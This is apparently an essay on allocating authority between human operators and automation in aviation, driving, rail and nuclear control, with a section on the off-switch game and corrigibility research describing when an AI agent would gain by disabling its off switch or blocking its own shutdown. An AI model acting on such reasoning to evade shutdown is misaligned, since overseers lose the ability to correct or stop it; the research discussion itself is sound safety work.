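Inagaki applied an expected-loss comparison to a decision that airline pilots must make in one or two seconds. If an engine fails while the aircraft is accelerating along the runway, the pilot must continue the takeoff or abort it. The right choice depends on V1, a speed the crew calculates beforehand from the aircraft's weight, the runway and the conditions. The pilot should abort below V1 but otherwise continue and then make an emergency landing, because at or above that speed the aircraft can no longer stop on the remaining runway but can climb with one engine out.

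The rule is simple but hard to apply, because in that second or two the pilot has to notice the alert, work out what has happened, decide and begin to close the throttles. A burst tyre or a bird strike can produce similar symptoms. At 140 knots, each second of hesitation uses up about 72 metres of runway.

Inagaki, in Scerbo and Mouloua's volume, reports that crews abort about one takeoff in 3,000, and that one abort in 1,000 ends with the aircraft overrunning the runway. That is about one overrun in three million takeoffs. In 58 per cent of those overruns, the crew aborted above V1. Crews could have avoided 80 per cent of the accidents by continuing the takeoff or using the correct stopping technique.

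Inagaki's model makes several assumptions about the alert and the pilot:

- The engine-failure alert may be false.
- The pilot needs time to respond and may misjudge whether the alert is true.
- Sometimes the pilot cannot tell either way. A "trustful" pilot then treats the engine as failed, and a "distrustful" pilot treats it as working.
- A wrong or late decision has a cost that depends on the situation.

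Inagaki then compared the expected loss, once the alert has sounded, for an automated decision and for each type of pilot.

| When the alert comes | Who should have authority |
|---|---|
| Well below V1 | The pilot |
| Below V1 but near it | Depends on the situation |
| Almost at V1, when only the computer can begin an abort in time | Depends on the situation |
| Almost at V1, when neither can begin an abort in time | The computer, which continues the takeoff |

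Well below V1, the pilot has time to recognise a false alert, and can still stop if the alert is real. In the last row, the pilot may remember that the engine failed before V1 and start to abort, without realising that the aircraft will have passed V1 by the time the brakes take effect. The computer avoids this mistake by continuing the takeoff, because stopping is now dangerous. Inagaki rules out using the computer to abort in this situation, arguing that no pilot would accept a machine that stopped a takeoff the pilot was trying to continue.

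Between these extremes, the answer depends on factors such as how reliable the alert is and how serious each error would be. Inagaki therefore concluded that designers should neither fully automate the decision nor always leave it to the pilot. Inagaki calls the general idea situation-adaptive autonomy, meaning that authority moves between person and machine as circumstances change, and the machine may act without an instruction when safety requires it.

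Another of the model's results applies even without automatic control. In every row of the table, the distrustful pilot had a lower expected loss than the trustful one. A pilot who cannot tell whether the engine has failed does better on average by continuing.

A better display could also remove part of the case for automation. The message "engine failure" means "abort" below V1 and "continue" above it, so the pilot has to interpret it under pressure. If the display showed "go" or "abort" instead, the pilot in the model would do as well as the computer when it is too late for either to stop. The case for automation would remain when only the computer can begin an abort in time. Inagaki reports that experiments with Takae and Moray supported this limit, since decisions were less accurate with a better display alone than when authority could shift between person and machine.

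These proofs show which choice has the lower expected loss under the model's assumptions, but not how many overruns an automatic system would prevent. With overruns as rare as one in three million takeoffs, even a low fault rate in the automation could outweigh the benefit.

Inagaki, Moray and Itoh also tested the idea with people, using a simulated heating plant. Thirty computer science students controlled the temperature and dealt with leaking or broken pipes. Warnings indicated whether to send a repair crew or shut the plant down, and were right 100, 90 or 70 per cent of the time, depending on the group. In one condition only the student could take these actions, while in the other the computer could also take them by itself.

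Far more accidents happened when only the student could act. But based on the results for needless shutdowns, Inagaki argued for keeping people in control as well, since they could avoid some of the shutdowns that a wrong warning would cause. Students with reliable warnings lost less water than the automation did for small leaks, but the automation did better for severe breaks, whether or not the warnings were reliable. This pattern fits the inequality, since a severe break raises L and an unreliable warning lowers p. The participants were students running a simplified plant, though, so the size of the difference may not carry over to trained operators.

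### Warning a driver or braking the car

Car drivers have less training than pilots, and a collision warning may come only a few seconds before impact. Inagaki (2005), in *Design of Human-Machine Interactions for Enhancing Comfort and Safety*, gives the example of a driver travelling fast on a dark night when the car warns of an obstacle ahead. The driver sees nothing and suspects a false alarm. The sensor may have detected a real obstacle, but the driver can't check in time, so even a careful driver may not respond.

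Inagaki and Sheridan (2012), in *Authority and Responsibility in Human-Machine Systems*, compared a warning with automatic braking when the vehicle ahead brakes hard and the driver does nothing. In their model, the computer must first detect the danger and then detect that the driver is not braking. If it does both correctly, it either warns the driver or applies the brakes.

Automatic braking prevents an accident if the computer recognises the danger and detects that the driver is not braking, so its chance of success is the product of these two probabilities. For a warning, this product is also multiplied by the chance that the driver responds properly. Suppose the computer recognises 95 per cent of dangerous situations and, in 99 per cent of cases, correctly detects that the driver is not braking. Automatic braking then prevents 94 per cent of the accidents. If 70 per cent of drivers respond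 in time to a warning, the warning prevents 66 per cent.

In this model, automatic braking always prevents at least as many accidents as a warning, because the model assumes that the brakes work whenever the computer applies them. Both designs activate needlessly at the same rate because they rely on the same sensors. An unneeded warning annoys the driver, but unneeded hard braking may cause a rear-end collision.

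The computer can reduce needless activations by collecting evidence for longer before it responds, but this leaves the driver less time to react to a warning. The delay therefore weakens the warning more than it weakens automatic braking, which needs no human reaction time.

Inagaki and Sheridan also considered a case where the computer has to stop the driver from acting, because the driver is about to change lanes into the path of a faster car. The computer can warn the driver, stiffen the steering wheel so that the driver has to push harder ("soft protection"), or temporarily ignore the steering input ("hard protection"). Hard protection prevents the most accidents, but it also blocks a safe lane change when the computer is wrong. Soft protection does less harm in a false alarm because the driver can push through, but the driver can also override a correct intervention.

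The computer is also more likely to be wrong about lane changes. It can tell reliably whether the driver is pressing the brake, but to intervene before a lane change it has to infer the driver's intention, for example from more frequent glances at the side mirror.

In driving-simulator experiments by Inagaki, Itoh and Nagai, drivers readily accepted automatic braking but did not fully accept hard protection against lane changes, even though hard protection prevented more accidents than a warning. Inagaki and Sheridan suggest that people accept a machine that does what they have failed to do but resist one that stops them from doing what they want. The computer in these experiments never made a mistake, so the resistance cannot have come from experiencing false alarms. Real systems make mistakes, which would probably make drivers less willing to accept them. Itoh, Inagaki and Moray (1999)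 also treated acceptance as an open question in *Trust in Situation-Adaptive Automation for Systems Safety*, although they considered automation whose authority can change necessary for safety.

### The principle of final human authority

Many human factors specialists think the operator should have authority over the machine by default. David Woods and Charles Billings, who developed human-centred automation, held that "the human must be maintained as the final authority over the automation". On this view, a machine may advise, warn and carry out instructions, but the operator makes the decisions.

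There are good reasons for the principle. Designers cannot foresee everything that may happen during a system's life, so somebody has to handle what they missed. Computers also fail because of faulty hardware, software errors or bad data. If a computer can take control by itself, the operator has to watch for wrong takeovers while also doing the original task.

Responsibility is another reason. In Aerospace America's *Professor Amy Pritchett Calls for Team Autonomy to Safeguard Global Airspace*, Pritchett explains that under US aviation rules, a pilot can delegate authority to automation and take it back, but remains responsible for the outcome of the flight. If the machine can overrule the pilot, the pilot may have to answer for an action they tried to prevent. The inequality does not account for this unfairness.

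A committee of the US National Research Council reached a similar position on air traffic control. As Inagaki recounts, it favoured a high degree of automation for gathering and analysing information, but wanted human controllers to make the decisions, with an exception for certain decision aids. This is consistent with the inequality if a wrong instruction to an aircraft can itself cause a collision, because C is then as large as L and a larger accident loss no longer favours automatic action.

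William Rouse, an early researcher on adaptive automation, identified the main weakness of the principle of human control, which is that people most need help when they are overloaded and have the least attention to spare for instructing a machine. An operator with enough time to request and supervise the help could probably do the task without it. In *Situation-Adaptive Responsibility Allocation for Human-Centered Automation*, Inagaki (1995) analyzed the question mathematically for large industrial systems. He allowed for operators who distrust the warning system or misunderstand the situation, and found that always keeping the human in control was not always the safest rule.

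An automatic system might have prevented the crash of a Boeing 757 near Cali, Colombia, in 1995 just by retracting the speed brakes, panels on the wings that increase drag. The flight was late, and the pilots accepted a more direct approach, although they were too high for it. They extended the speed brakes to descend faster, then gave the flight computer a wrong command and flew into a mountainous area without realising it. When the ground proximity warning sounded, the pilot pulled up at once and applied maximum thrust, but the speed brakes were still out and the aircraft hit a mountain.

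Inagaki argues that automatically retracting the speed brakes at maximum thrust could have prevented the Cali crash. It is hard to think of a situation in which a pilot would want maximum thrust with the speed brakes extended, so p is close to one and C is close to zero. The pilot had also responded correctly to the warning, except that he left the speed brakes extended and had only seconds to notice. Retracting them would have helped him do what he was already trying to do. Automatic action is therefore much easier to justify in this case than when it would overrule an operator's deliberate choice.

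Inagaki replies to Woods and Billings that the operator can approve such actions in advance. A pilot who has agreed beforehand that the speed brakes should retract at maximum thrust has already exercised authority, so the machine can retract them in an emergency without further instruction.

The reply works well when the trigger is narrow enough for operators to understand what they are approving. It is weaker when the trigger depends on a broad judgement, such as whether a situation is "dangerous", because operators cannot know in advance which situations will qualify. Pilots may also have little say if an airline or manufacturer chooses the system. An employer's advance approval addresses the worry about uncontrolled machines better than it addresses the worry about the pilot's responsibility.

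### The off-switch game

In the cases so far, the machine protects people from a hazard that the operator might mishandle. In other cases, the machine itself may be the hazard, and a human is ready to switch it off. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) uses game theory to work out when a machine that chooses its actions by calculating their value would have a reason not to disable its off switch.

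The game has two players, a human and a robot. The robot is considering an action whose value to the human is U, which may be positive or negative. The robot's goal is to maximise that value, but it has only a probability distribution over U, whereas the human knows U. The robot can do one of three things:

- It can act at once, bypassing the switch. The result is worth U.
- It can switch itself off, which is worth zero.
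- It can propose the action and wait. The human then allows it, which is worth U, or switches the robot off, which is worth zero.

A perfectly rational human allows the action when U is positive and stops it when U is negative, so waiting is never worse for the robot than acting or switching itself off. Waiting is strictly better if the robot assigns some probability to both positive and negative values of U.

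Suppose the robot estimates a 70 per cent chance that the action is worth 10 and a 30 per cent chance that it is worth −20. Acting without waiting is worth 0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 20 = 1 on average. Waiting for a human who always judges correctly is worth 0.7 × 10 = 7, because the human blocks the action when it would do harm. The robot gains 6 on average by leaving the switch working, for the same reason that free and reliable information never makes a decision-maker worse off.

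The result depends on the human's choice carrying information about U. If the human pressed the switch at random, the robot would gain nothing by waiting instead of choosing the better of acting and switching itself off.

Real people fall somewhere between these extremes. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues model a human who allows the action with probability

1 ÷ (1 + e^(−U/β))

where β measures how error-prone the human is. At β = 0 the human is perfect, and as β grows the choice approaches a coin toss. Mistakes are rarer when more is at stake. With β = 10, the human wrongly stops an action worth 10 about 27 per cent of the time and wrongly allows one worth −20 about 12 per cent of the time.

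| Robot's belief about the action | Act at once | Wait for a perfect human | Wait for the error-prone human |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% chance of +10, 30% chance of −20 | 1 | 7 | 4.4 |
| 95% chance of +10, 5% chance of −20 | 8.5 | 9.5 | 6.8 |

With the same error-prone human, the unsure robot still does better by waiting, but the confident robot does better by bypassing the switch. A robot that is certain of U has no reason to wait for anyone who might make a mistake.

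Sometimes it is right to bypass the human. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool. The car's task is clear and the toddler cannot judge its driving, so it would be irresponsible to give the toddler an off switch. In the inequality, the toddler's q is low and h is high.

The danger is a robot that is confident but wrong, because the calculation uses the robot's own belief and nothing in the game corrects it. *The Veto Variable* (2026) therefore stresses that the argument needs both a calibrated machine, whose confidence matches how often it is right, and a reasonably rational human. An independent protective layer does not depend on the controller's confidence, which is a strong reason not to leave the decision about the switch to the machine that the switch is meant to stop.

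### When knowledge is unequal or asking is costly

In the original game, the human has all the relevant knowledge about the action's value. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) formalizes this by having the value drawn at random at the start and revealed only to the human. In practice, the human knows things the machine does not, but the machine may also have sensor readings that the human lacks.

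*The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2024) proves that when a human and a machine each have only part of the relevant information, the machine may gain by disabling the switch even if the human is perfectly rational. Suppose the machine has evidence that an action is worth 10, while the human has information suggesting that it is worth −5. The human, reasoning correctly from that information, would stop the machine. Waiting is then worth 0 to the machine, and acting is worth 10. The driver on the dark road is in a similar position to this human. According to the paper, simple attempts to make a machine defer under partial information may backfire.

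Asking also takes time and attention. In *The Oversight Game* (2025), the machine chooses whether to act or ask, while the human chooses whether to trust or oversee it. The original off-switch game is the special case in which the human always oversees and can only permit the action or shut the machine down. In the 2025 game, the machine's reason to ask comes from rewards it has learned, and it need not be uncertain about what the human wants.

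*A Contextual-Bandit Oversight Game with Two-Sided Informational Asymmetry* (2026) assigns one penalty to asking and another to overseeing. If the machine asks and the human corrects it, the gain is the value of the correction minus both penalties. If the machine asks and the human trusts it, the result is a loss equal to the asking penalty. Suppose a correction is worth 20, and the penalties are 1 for asking and 3 for overseeing. Each question that leads to a correction gains 16 and each one that doesn't loses 1, so asking is worthwhile on average if more than about 6 per cent of questions lead to a correction.

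The analysis also shows why a machine should not ask about everything. If it asks only in risky situations, the human can infer from the question that something may be wrong. Constant requests for approval remove that information, so the human has to respond the same way to safe and risky cases. This can make the human's answers less useful even before fatigue sets in.

Other researchers would give the machine a direct reason to accept correction that does not depend on how unsure it is. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) adapts the partially observable game and specifies a small set of values intended to guarantee corrigibility, meaning that the machine lets people correct it or turn it off. Under its definition, a switch works if the machine ends up off whenever it waits and the human replies "off". These values remove the incentive problem in the model, but developers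 would still have to build a machine that has them.

Complete obedience also has drawbacks. *The Veto Variable* cites work by Milli, Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and Russell on people who give imperfect orders. A machine that infers what such a person wants can serve that person better than one that follows every order literally, provided its model of the person is good. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) also accounts for human error in the shutdown command, and considers machines that interfere by blocking their own shutdown or causing it. The aim is a machine that does neither and still does useful work.

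*Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) questions whether one rule should cover every situation. It makes the required behaviour depend on specified circumstances, because a shutdown that is right in one setting may be wrong in another. It also drops the usual ban on a machine causing people to request its shutdown, because a machine whose actions would lead to catastrophe should be free to encourage people to stop it. Under the ban, the operator would have to notice the danger without the machine's help.

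## How well do people respond in the first seconds and minutes?

Whether a machine should wait depends heavily on q, the chance that the operator deals with a real hazard in time. Measured values vary widely. In one simulator study, all 18 airline pilots handled emergencies they had rehearsed, but radar recordings show that crews correctly follow fewer than a third of instructions to climb away from another aircraft. Part of the difference comes from how much time people have and whether they expect and understand the event.

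### Pilots surprised by a familiar emergency

Casner, Geven and Williams tested 18 active Boeing 747 pilots in a simulator, according to the Human Factors and Ergonomics Society's *How prepared is your pilot to deal with an emergency?* (2015). The pilots faced a stall (a loss of lift when the wing meets the air at too steep an angle), wind shear near the ground and an engine failure on take-off. Every pilot responded correctly when these emergencies came as they do in training, but the pilots frequently struggled or made critical errors when the emergencies came in unfamiliar ways. *A narrative review of the interconnection between pilot acute stress, startle, and surprise effects in the aviation context* adds that the pilots took longer to respond when an event surprised them.

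In *The Influence of Surprise on Upset Recovery Performance in Airline Pilots*, Landman, Groen and colleagues (2017) point out that Casner's team did not report checking how surprised the pilots were. Landman's team ran a more tightly controlled test with 20 airline pilots, who first practised recovering from stalls. Each pilot then faced the same stall twice, once with a warning and once without. To disguise the unannounced stall, the researchers said that the next part of the session was about motion illusions. Just as the stall began, they asked the pilot to look down at a chart and rate any sickness.

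| | Stall expected | Stall a surprise |
|---|---|---|
| Average time to first control input | 2.0 s | 4.1 s |
| Disconnected the automatic throttle first | 11 of 20 | 6 of 20 |
| Gave priority to pushing the nose down | 16 of 20 | 6 of 20 |
| Kept the nose down enough to prevent further stall warnings | 10 of 20 | 5 of 20 |
| Used the trim to help | 9 of 20 | 3 of 20 |

The distraction probably accounts for some of the extra two seconds, since the pilots were looking away from their instruments. It explains less about why fewer of them then gave priority to pushing the nose down, the essential step in recovering from a stall, which most had done when they knew what was coming. All 20 still recovered, losing about 1,700 feet on average, compared with 1,500 when they expected the stall. They reported similar anxiety in both conditions, which suggests that their main difficulty was misunderstanding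 the situation. One pilot described having a different "mental image" of the task and needing to switch.

Surprise differs from startle, the body's reaction to something sudden and threatening. In *Relationships Between Pilots' Startle and Surprise Responses and Information-Processing Performance*, Chen, Landman and colleagues (2026) measured both in 26 pilots, who flew eight simulated scenarios while clicking a button to sort spoken numbers into odd and even. Each extra point on a five-point startle scale slowed their answers by about 0.05 seconds, so going from the bottom of the scale to the top would add only about 0.2 seconds. Surprise had no significant effect.

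An engine failure slowed pilots' answers by about 0.26 seconds compared with a normal take-off, even after the researchers allowed for startle and surprise. It also cut accuracy by about 25 percentage points. Pilots had to correct the aircraft by hand after the engine failure, and their answers stayed slower throughout the 28 seconds of measurement. The slowing faded quickly after a lightning strike or a blank display, neither of which required a correction.

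These results are compatible with Landman and colleagues' earlier ones, because the number-sorting task measured how much attention pilots had to spare, while the stall test measured whether they chose the right action. A protective layer might need to act for only a few seconds to cover the startle reflex, but a pilot who has misunderstood the situation may need help for much longer.

### Five seconds to avoid another aircraft

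The collision avoidance system TCAS allows pilots about five seconds to begin responding to its instructions, called resolution advisories (RAs). In *The assessment of pilot compliance with TCAS RAs, TCAS mode selection*, Michalski and Drozdowski (2022) used a year of radar recordings from busy European airspace to see how crews responded. They examined 1,176 advisories that lasted at least eight seconds, but could not assess about one in eight because the radar messages lacked the required vertical speed.

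The responses were judged in two ways. The strict method checked whether the aircraft had reached the required vertical speed after eight seconds. The other allowed for a five-second reaction and the time an aircraft needs to change its vertical speed.

| Response after eight seconds | Strict method | Allowing for reaction time |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 38% | 55% |
| Too weak | 24%, including no response | 31% |
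| No response | Not separated | 9% |
| Opposite | 34% | 1% |
| Excessive | 5% | 4% |

The strict method counts a third of crews as responding opposite to the instruction, though most of them were probably still completing the right manoeuvre. If an aircraft is climbing when TCAS issues an instruction to level off, this method counts the response as opposite until the climb has nearly stopped. The second method counts it as opposite only if the crew changes the vertical speed in the wrong direction.

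Extra time did not help every crew. After eight seconds, 35 crews had not responded to an instruction to climb. The instruction ended within the next four seconds for 13 of them. Of the other 22, 20 had still not responded and two had begun to move the wrong way. Crews did much better when they only had to level off, and about two-thirds were responding correctly after eight seconds. They were also more likely to follow an instruction to climb or descend if the aircraft was already moving in that direction.

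Michalski and Drozdowski did not investigate why crews failed to comply. Some crews may have seen the other aircraft and decided the manoeuvre was unnecessary, so the failures may not all show an inability to respond. But crews also ignored advisories at high altitude, where they are less likely to see the other aircraft in time. Following the advisory seems to increase vertical separation. In the closest encounters, aircraft that descended as instructed passed an average of 407 feet above or below the other aircraft, compared with 60 feet for those that did the opposite. These averages come from only four and two cases, respectively.

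*Pilot compliance to TCAS resolution advisories* (Pritchett and Fleming, 2013) reported better results from an experiment. Pilots complied for 96.6 per cent of an advisory's duration on average, but complied fully in only 68 per cent of runs. A training programme improved compliance. Automating the response also increased full compliance, but greatly reduced the time in compliance when the aircraft had to climb through the other aircraft's altitude. Automation can therefore improve average performance but worsen it in a particular manoeuvre. Airbus offers an autopilot function that helps crews follow advisories, and cites Eurocontrol's finding of poor compliance as a reason to use it.

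### How long a driver needs to take over

Some automated cars let drivers stop watching the road but signal them to take over when the system reaches its limits. *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019) combined 129 studies with 4,556 participants. On average, drivers took 2.7 seconds to brake, steer or press a button after the signal or a critical event. The averages for individual test conditions ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds. The longest came from an experiment with a 60-second countdown, so it reflects how long drivers take when nothing is urgent more than how long they need.

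Holding a phone or other device added 1.3 seconds to drivers' response time on average. Drivers were a second faster the second time they took over in an experiment. In a few studies, a sound or vibration cut response time by 1.4 seconds compared with a visual signal alone. Age had no consistent effect.

Takeover time ends with the driver's first input, when the car may still be heading for an obstacle. *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (Liang, Calvert and van Lint, 2026) therefore treats the time a driver should have as the takeover time plus a buffer for completing the manoeuvre. In the studies it compares, the average takeover took 2.65 seconds and the recommended buffer averaged 6 seconds. Recommendations for the total ranged from 5 to 15 seconds. If the allowance is too long, a driver who sees no danger may take the request to take over for a false alarm.

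UN Regulation 157, which covers automated lane-keeping systems, gives the driver at least ten seconds to respond to a request to take over. The car keeps driving during that time. If the driver does not respond, the car starts a "minimum risk manoeuvre", normally slowing to a stop. A severe fault can justify starting the manoeuvre at once, and if a collision is imminent, the system has to brake or steer by itself.

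Ten seconds is reasonable for an alert driver approaching the end of a motorway section, since the exit can be predicted well in advance. But slow responses are more common than one would expect from the average. Suppose takeover times average 3 seconds with a standard deviation of 1.5 seconds and follow a log-normal distribution, which has a long tail of slow responses. About one driver in 370 would then need more than ten seconds just to make a first input. If a harder situation raised the average to 5 seconds and the standard deviation to 3, about one in 16 would. Zhang and colleagues found that the spread tends to grow with the average.

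The allowance is also far too long for some dangers. A car travelling at 130 km/h covers 361 metres in ten seconds. If its sensors first detect debris 100 metres ahead, it will reach the debris in less than three seconds, so a request to the driver cannot replace automatic braking. *Research on Takeover Safety of Intelligent Vehicles Based on Accident Scenarios* describes two real cars that issued a takeover request only about half a second before they left their lane. Few drivers who relied on the request could have responded in time.

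Drivers who have been asleep may need longer than ten seconds. *The arousal paradox in critical task performance in automated driving* describes a simulator study in which some participants could sleep in a reclined seat and then had 30 seconds to take over before the car stopped. Liang and colleagues propose that the car predict each driver's takeover time and adjust the time allowed, but such predictions have errors, so a fallback that works when nobody responds is still necessary.

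### Air France 447

On 1 June 2009, an Airbus A330 was flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris when ice crystals blocked its airspeed probes and the readings became inconsistent. The autopilot and automatic thrust disconnected, and the flight computers switched to a mode without the usual protection against stalling. The captain was resting outside the cockpit. The two co-pilots suddenly had to fly by hand at 35,000 feet, in the dark and in turbulence, without knowing which instruments to trust.

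The aircraft was still flying normally. If the crew had held its pitch and thrust steady, it would probably have stayed safe until valid airspeed readings returned, which took about a minute. Instead, the pilot at the controls pulled the nose up, and the aircraft climbed to nearly 38,000 feet and lost speed. A continuous stall warning began 46 seconds after the autopilot disconnected and lasted 54 seconds, but the pilot kept pulling the nose up. The captain returned about a minute and a half after the disconnection, by which time the aircraft was stalled and falling. It hit the Atlantic four minutes and 23 seconds after the disconnection, killing all 228 people on board.

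The French investigation bureau, the BEA, concluded in its 2012 report that the crew never identified the stall. They had not trained for unreliable airspeed or manual flying at high altitude. The stall warning may have added to the confusion. It stopped when the measured airspeed fell so low that the computers rejected the data, and came back when the pilot lowered the nose, so the correct action seemed to set it off.

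The autopilot's disconnection was defensible because acting on false airspeed can be dangerous. But the fault that stopped the automation also took away information the pilots needed. The instruments that measured pitch were still working, so a backup that held pitch and thrust for a minute might have given the crew time to understand the fault, although nobody can be sure it would have prevented the accident.

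### The first half-hour in a nuclear control room

Nuclear engineers have tried to plot how much operators benefit from extra time. The best-known curve, from Swain and Guttmann's 1983 handbook on the Technique for Human Error Rate Prediction (THERP), gives the estimated probability that a control-room crew has still not diagnosed a single abnormal event after a given time.

| Time since the alarm | Chance of no correct diagnosis |
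|---|---|
| 1 minute | Certain |
| 10 minutes | 1 in 10 |
| 20 minutes | 1 in 100 |
| 30 minutes | 1 in 1,000 |
| 60 minutes | 1 in 10,000 |

By these figures, a crew with ten minutes is about as reliable as the minimum for a trip at safety integrity level 1, and a crew with 30 minutes matches level 3. The comparison overstates the crew's reliability because the curve covers only diagnosis, and someone may still carry out the right plan incorrectly. If a second event overlaps the first, the early part of the curve shifts about ten minutes later, so the chance of failure after 20 minutes becomes 1 in 10.

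The figures are also uncertain, because Swain and Guttmann relied largely on expert judgement. They estimated that the true 20-minute and 30-minute values could be up to ten times higher or lower. Testing a failure rate of 1 in 1,000 directly would take thousands of simulator runs with qualified crews, and no plant can spare its crews for that many.

Smaller experiments can still show when the curve is misleading. In the International HRA Empirical Study, 14 licensed crews dealt with a ruptured steam-generator tube in a simulator in Halden, Norway. In the simple version, 13 crews identified and isolated the damaged generator within 20 minutes. In the harder version, a steam-line break hid the usual signs, and only seven did so within 25 minutes. The task included isolating the generator as well as diagnosing the fault, so the results do not test the curve exactly, but they suggest that it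 can be far too optimistic when an event is confusing.

The same study showed that one misleading indicator can delay a crew's response. Later in the harder scenario, a relief valve leaked. Seven crews had an indicator that wrongly showed the valve was closed, and none of them ordered the backup valve shut within five minutes, while all seven crews with a correct indicator did. Both groups had the same time and similar training.

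Many nuclear designers avoid relying on a fast diagnosis by operators. Under the 30-minute rule used in Germany and several other European countries, automatic systems must be able to control a design-basis accident for the first half-hour without operator action. The American standard ANSI/ANS-58.8 sets shorter minimum times that depend on the type of event. Operators may act sooner, but the plant's safety must not depend on it. These limits are deliberately cautious and rest on engineering judgement supported by simulator exercises.

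Analysts of process plants follow a similar convention. They commonly assume that an operator who responds to an alarm will fail at least one time in ten, and they don't count the operator as a safeguard at all if there is too little time to diagnose the problem and act. Designers can therefore give an operator a role in responding to a slow hazard, but only if the instruments make the hazard recognisable.

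### What simulators cannot show

People in a simulator know that researchers will probably give them a problem, which is an advantage over everyday work, where years may pass between emergencies. Landman and colleagues used a cover story, but it could not fully remove this advantage because the pilots had practised stalls shortly beforehand. Zhang and colleagues found that people take over one second faster the second time than the first, which shows that even a little preparation can change the result.

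Participants also know they cannot die. Chen and colleagues think startle was probably weaker in their simulator than it would be in a real emergency. But the lack of danger may also make some people respond less urgently. Most simulator results are probably too favourable, but no standard correction converts them into real failure rates.

Real-world records have a different weakness, since the people in them may not be typical. Liang and colleagues calculated an average response time of only 1.14 seconds from 1,143 takeovers reported by four vehicle manufacturers. The drivers were probably trained testers who were watching the road and expected the system to need help. A driver reading a message would probably respond more slowly. Only five of the 129 studies that Zhang and colleagues combined used a real car.

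### Matching the intervention to the failure

The Flight Safety Foundation notes that crews in several recent fatal accidents typically acted too late or did the wrong thing. These are different problems for a designer, because a late response may mean that the person never noticed the danger or froze, while a wrong one may mean that they misdiagnosed the problem or carried out the right plan poorly.

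| Failure | What the machine can detect | Suitable automatic response |
|---|---|---|
| Not noticing | No relevant input | Warn through another sense, then act if there is still no response |
| Freezing | No relevant input after a clear warning | Act without further warnings and hold a safe state |
| Misdiagnosing | Input that suits a different problem | Show the correct action, then intervene at the safety limit |
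| Acting wrongly | The right kind of input, but too weak, too strong or in the wrong order | Complete or limit the person's input |

When an operator does not respond to a warning, a machine can rarely detect whether they missed it or froze. Radar recordings do not show which happened either, or whether the operator deliberately ignored an advisory. If time is short, the reason does not matter, because the machine has to act in each case. If there is more time, a sound or vibration may alert someone who missed a visual signal, but repeating a loud alarm is less likely to help someone who heard it and cannot act.

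Misdiagnosis is harder to catch because the operator may be actively responding, but in the wrong way. On Air France 447, the pilot was moving the controls throughout the stall, so a system that intervened only when the pilot did nothing would have stayed inactive. The trigger has to check whether the operator is making the response the danger requires, or whether the danger is receding. It also needs sensors that do not share the fault that misled the operator.

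When the operator has understood the problem but acts too weakly, the machine may only need to strengthen the response. Nearly a third of crews in the European radar study were in roughly this position, moving the right way but not fast enough. As with the speed brakes at Cali, the machine would help them do what they were already trying to do.

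## What happens when an automatic layer meets a trained habit?

In an emergency, an operator with a well-practised response may cancel, undo or resist the automatic intervention, whereas one who freezes at least does not interfere with the protective layer. The practised operator may also act quickly and confidently, because the same response has been right on almost every earlier occasion.

### Strong but wrong

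The psychologist James Reason used the phrase "strong but wrong" for errors in which a person does what usually works instead of what the situation needs. The Flight Safety Foundation recounts one of his own. He was about to spoon tea into a teapot when the cat clamoured for attention, and he put cat food in the pot instead. He could do either task without thinking, and both meant putting something into a container.

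A practised action needs little attention, but checking whether it fits the situation needs more. Reason explains in *The Nature and Varieties of Human Error* that a distraction can use up a person's attention at the critical moment, so the habit runs unchecked. Expectation can also affect what people see. Train drivers occasionally see a red signal as green because they are used to a green one at that spot.

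Stress should make such errors more likely because it leaves less attention for checking. Schwabe and Wolf reported in 2009 and 2010 that stressed people relied more on trained responses and less on whether they still wanted the result. Consistent with this, *Stress diminishes outcome but enhances response representations during instrumental learning* (2022) found that stress weakened the brain signals that represented an action's outcome and strengthened those that represented the response.

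Smeets, Ashton and colleagues (2023), in *Does stress consistently favor habits over goal-directed behaviors*, describe the evidence since Schwabe and Wolf that stress makes people more habitual as equivocal. *No evidence for increased habitual or decreased goal-directed action control* (2025) reports two experiments that caused stress in different ways, and neither made people more habitual. Trained responses interfered substantially with correct ones in both the stressed and the unstressed groups. This is consistent with Reason's view that stress makes errors more likely but is neither necessary nor sufficient for them. A designer therefore can't assume that habits will cause trouble only in emergencies.

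### Cancelling the warning by reflex

British trains have a protective layer that drivers cancel as part of their normal work. The Automatic Warning System (AWS), which dates from the 1930s, uses magnets in the track about 200 yards before a signal. If the signal is green, a bell sounds in the cab. Otherwise a horn sounds, and the brakes come on unless the driver vetoes them by pressing a button within a few seconds. Pressing the button also turns a disc in the cab yellow and black, as a reminder of the warning.

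The designers assumed that a driver who pressed the button would also act on the signal. But the same horn sounds for red and yellow signals, and the railway later used it for speed restrictions and some level crossings too. Many of these warnings need no immediate braking, so drivers get a lot of practice at pressing the button and carrying on.

In *Assessing the Human Factors risks in extending the use of AWS*, McLeod, Walker and Mills surveyed 277 drivers, 155 of whom (56 per cent) said they had cancelled a warning "automatically" at least once. Most said it had happened only a few times, and about 2 per cent said it happened every day. These figures may be too low, because people are bad at remembering what they did without thinking.

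The researchers also had a small sample of train recorder data covering 11 horn warnings. In seven cases, the driver was already pressing the button before the horn sounded, presumably after seeing the magnet ahead. In the other four, the driver took 0.6 seconds on average. A driver who presses quickly may already have seen the signal, but a press that comes before the warning cannot show that the driver has understood the warning, which was the button's purpose. People who approve an AI agent's requests all day may form a similar habit.

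A driver can also notice the warning and misunderstand it. According to McLeod and colleagues, the most common cause of passing a red signal between 1996 and 2002 was a failure to respond to the caution signal before it. In these cases the driver cancelled the horn correctly but misjudged what it required. For example, if a speed restriction and a signal are close together, the driver may think a warning about the signal refers to the restriction.

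On 5 October 1999, a commuter train leaving London Paddington passed a red signal at Ladbroke Grove and hit an express at a combined speed of 130 mph. Thirty-one people died, including both drivers. The commuter train's driver had cancelled three warnings, for a double yellow signal, a single yellow and the red. The train was accelerating when it passed the red signal, about two seconds after the driver cancelled the third warning.

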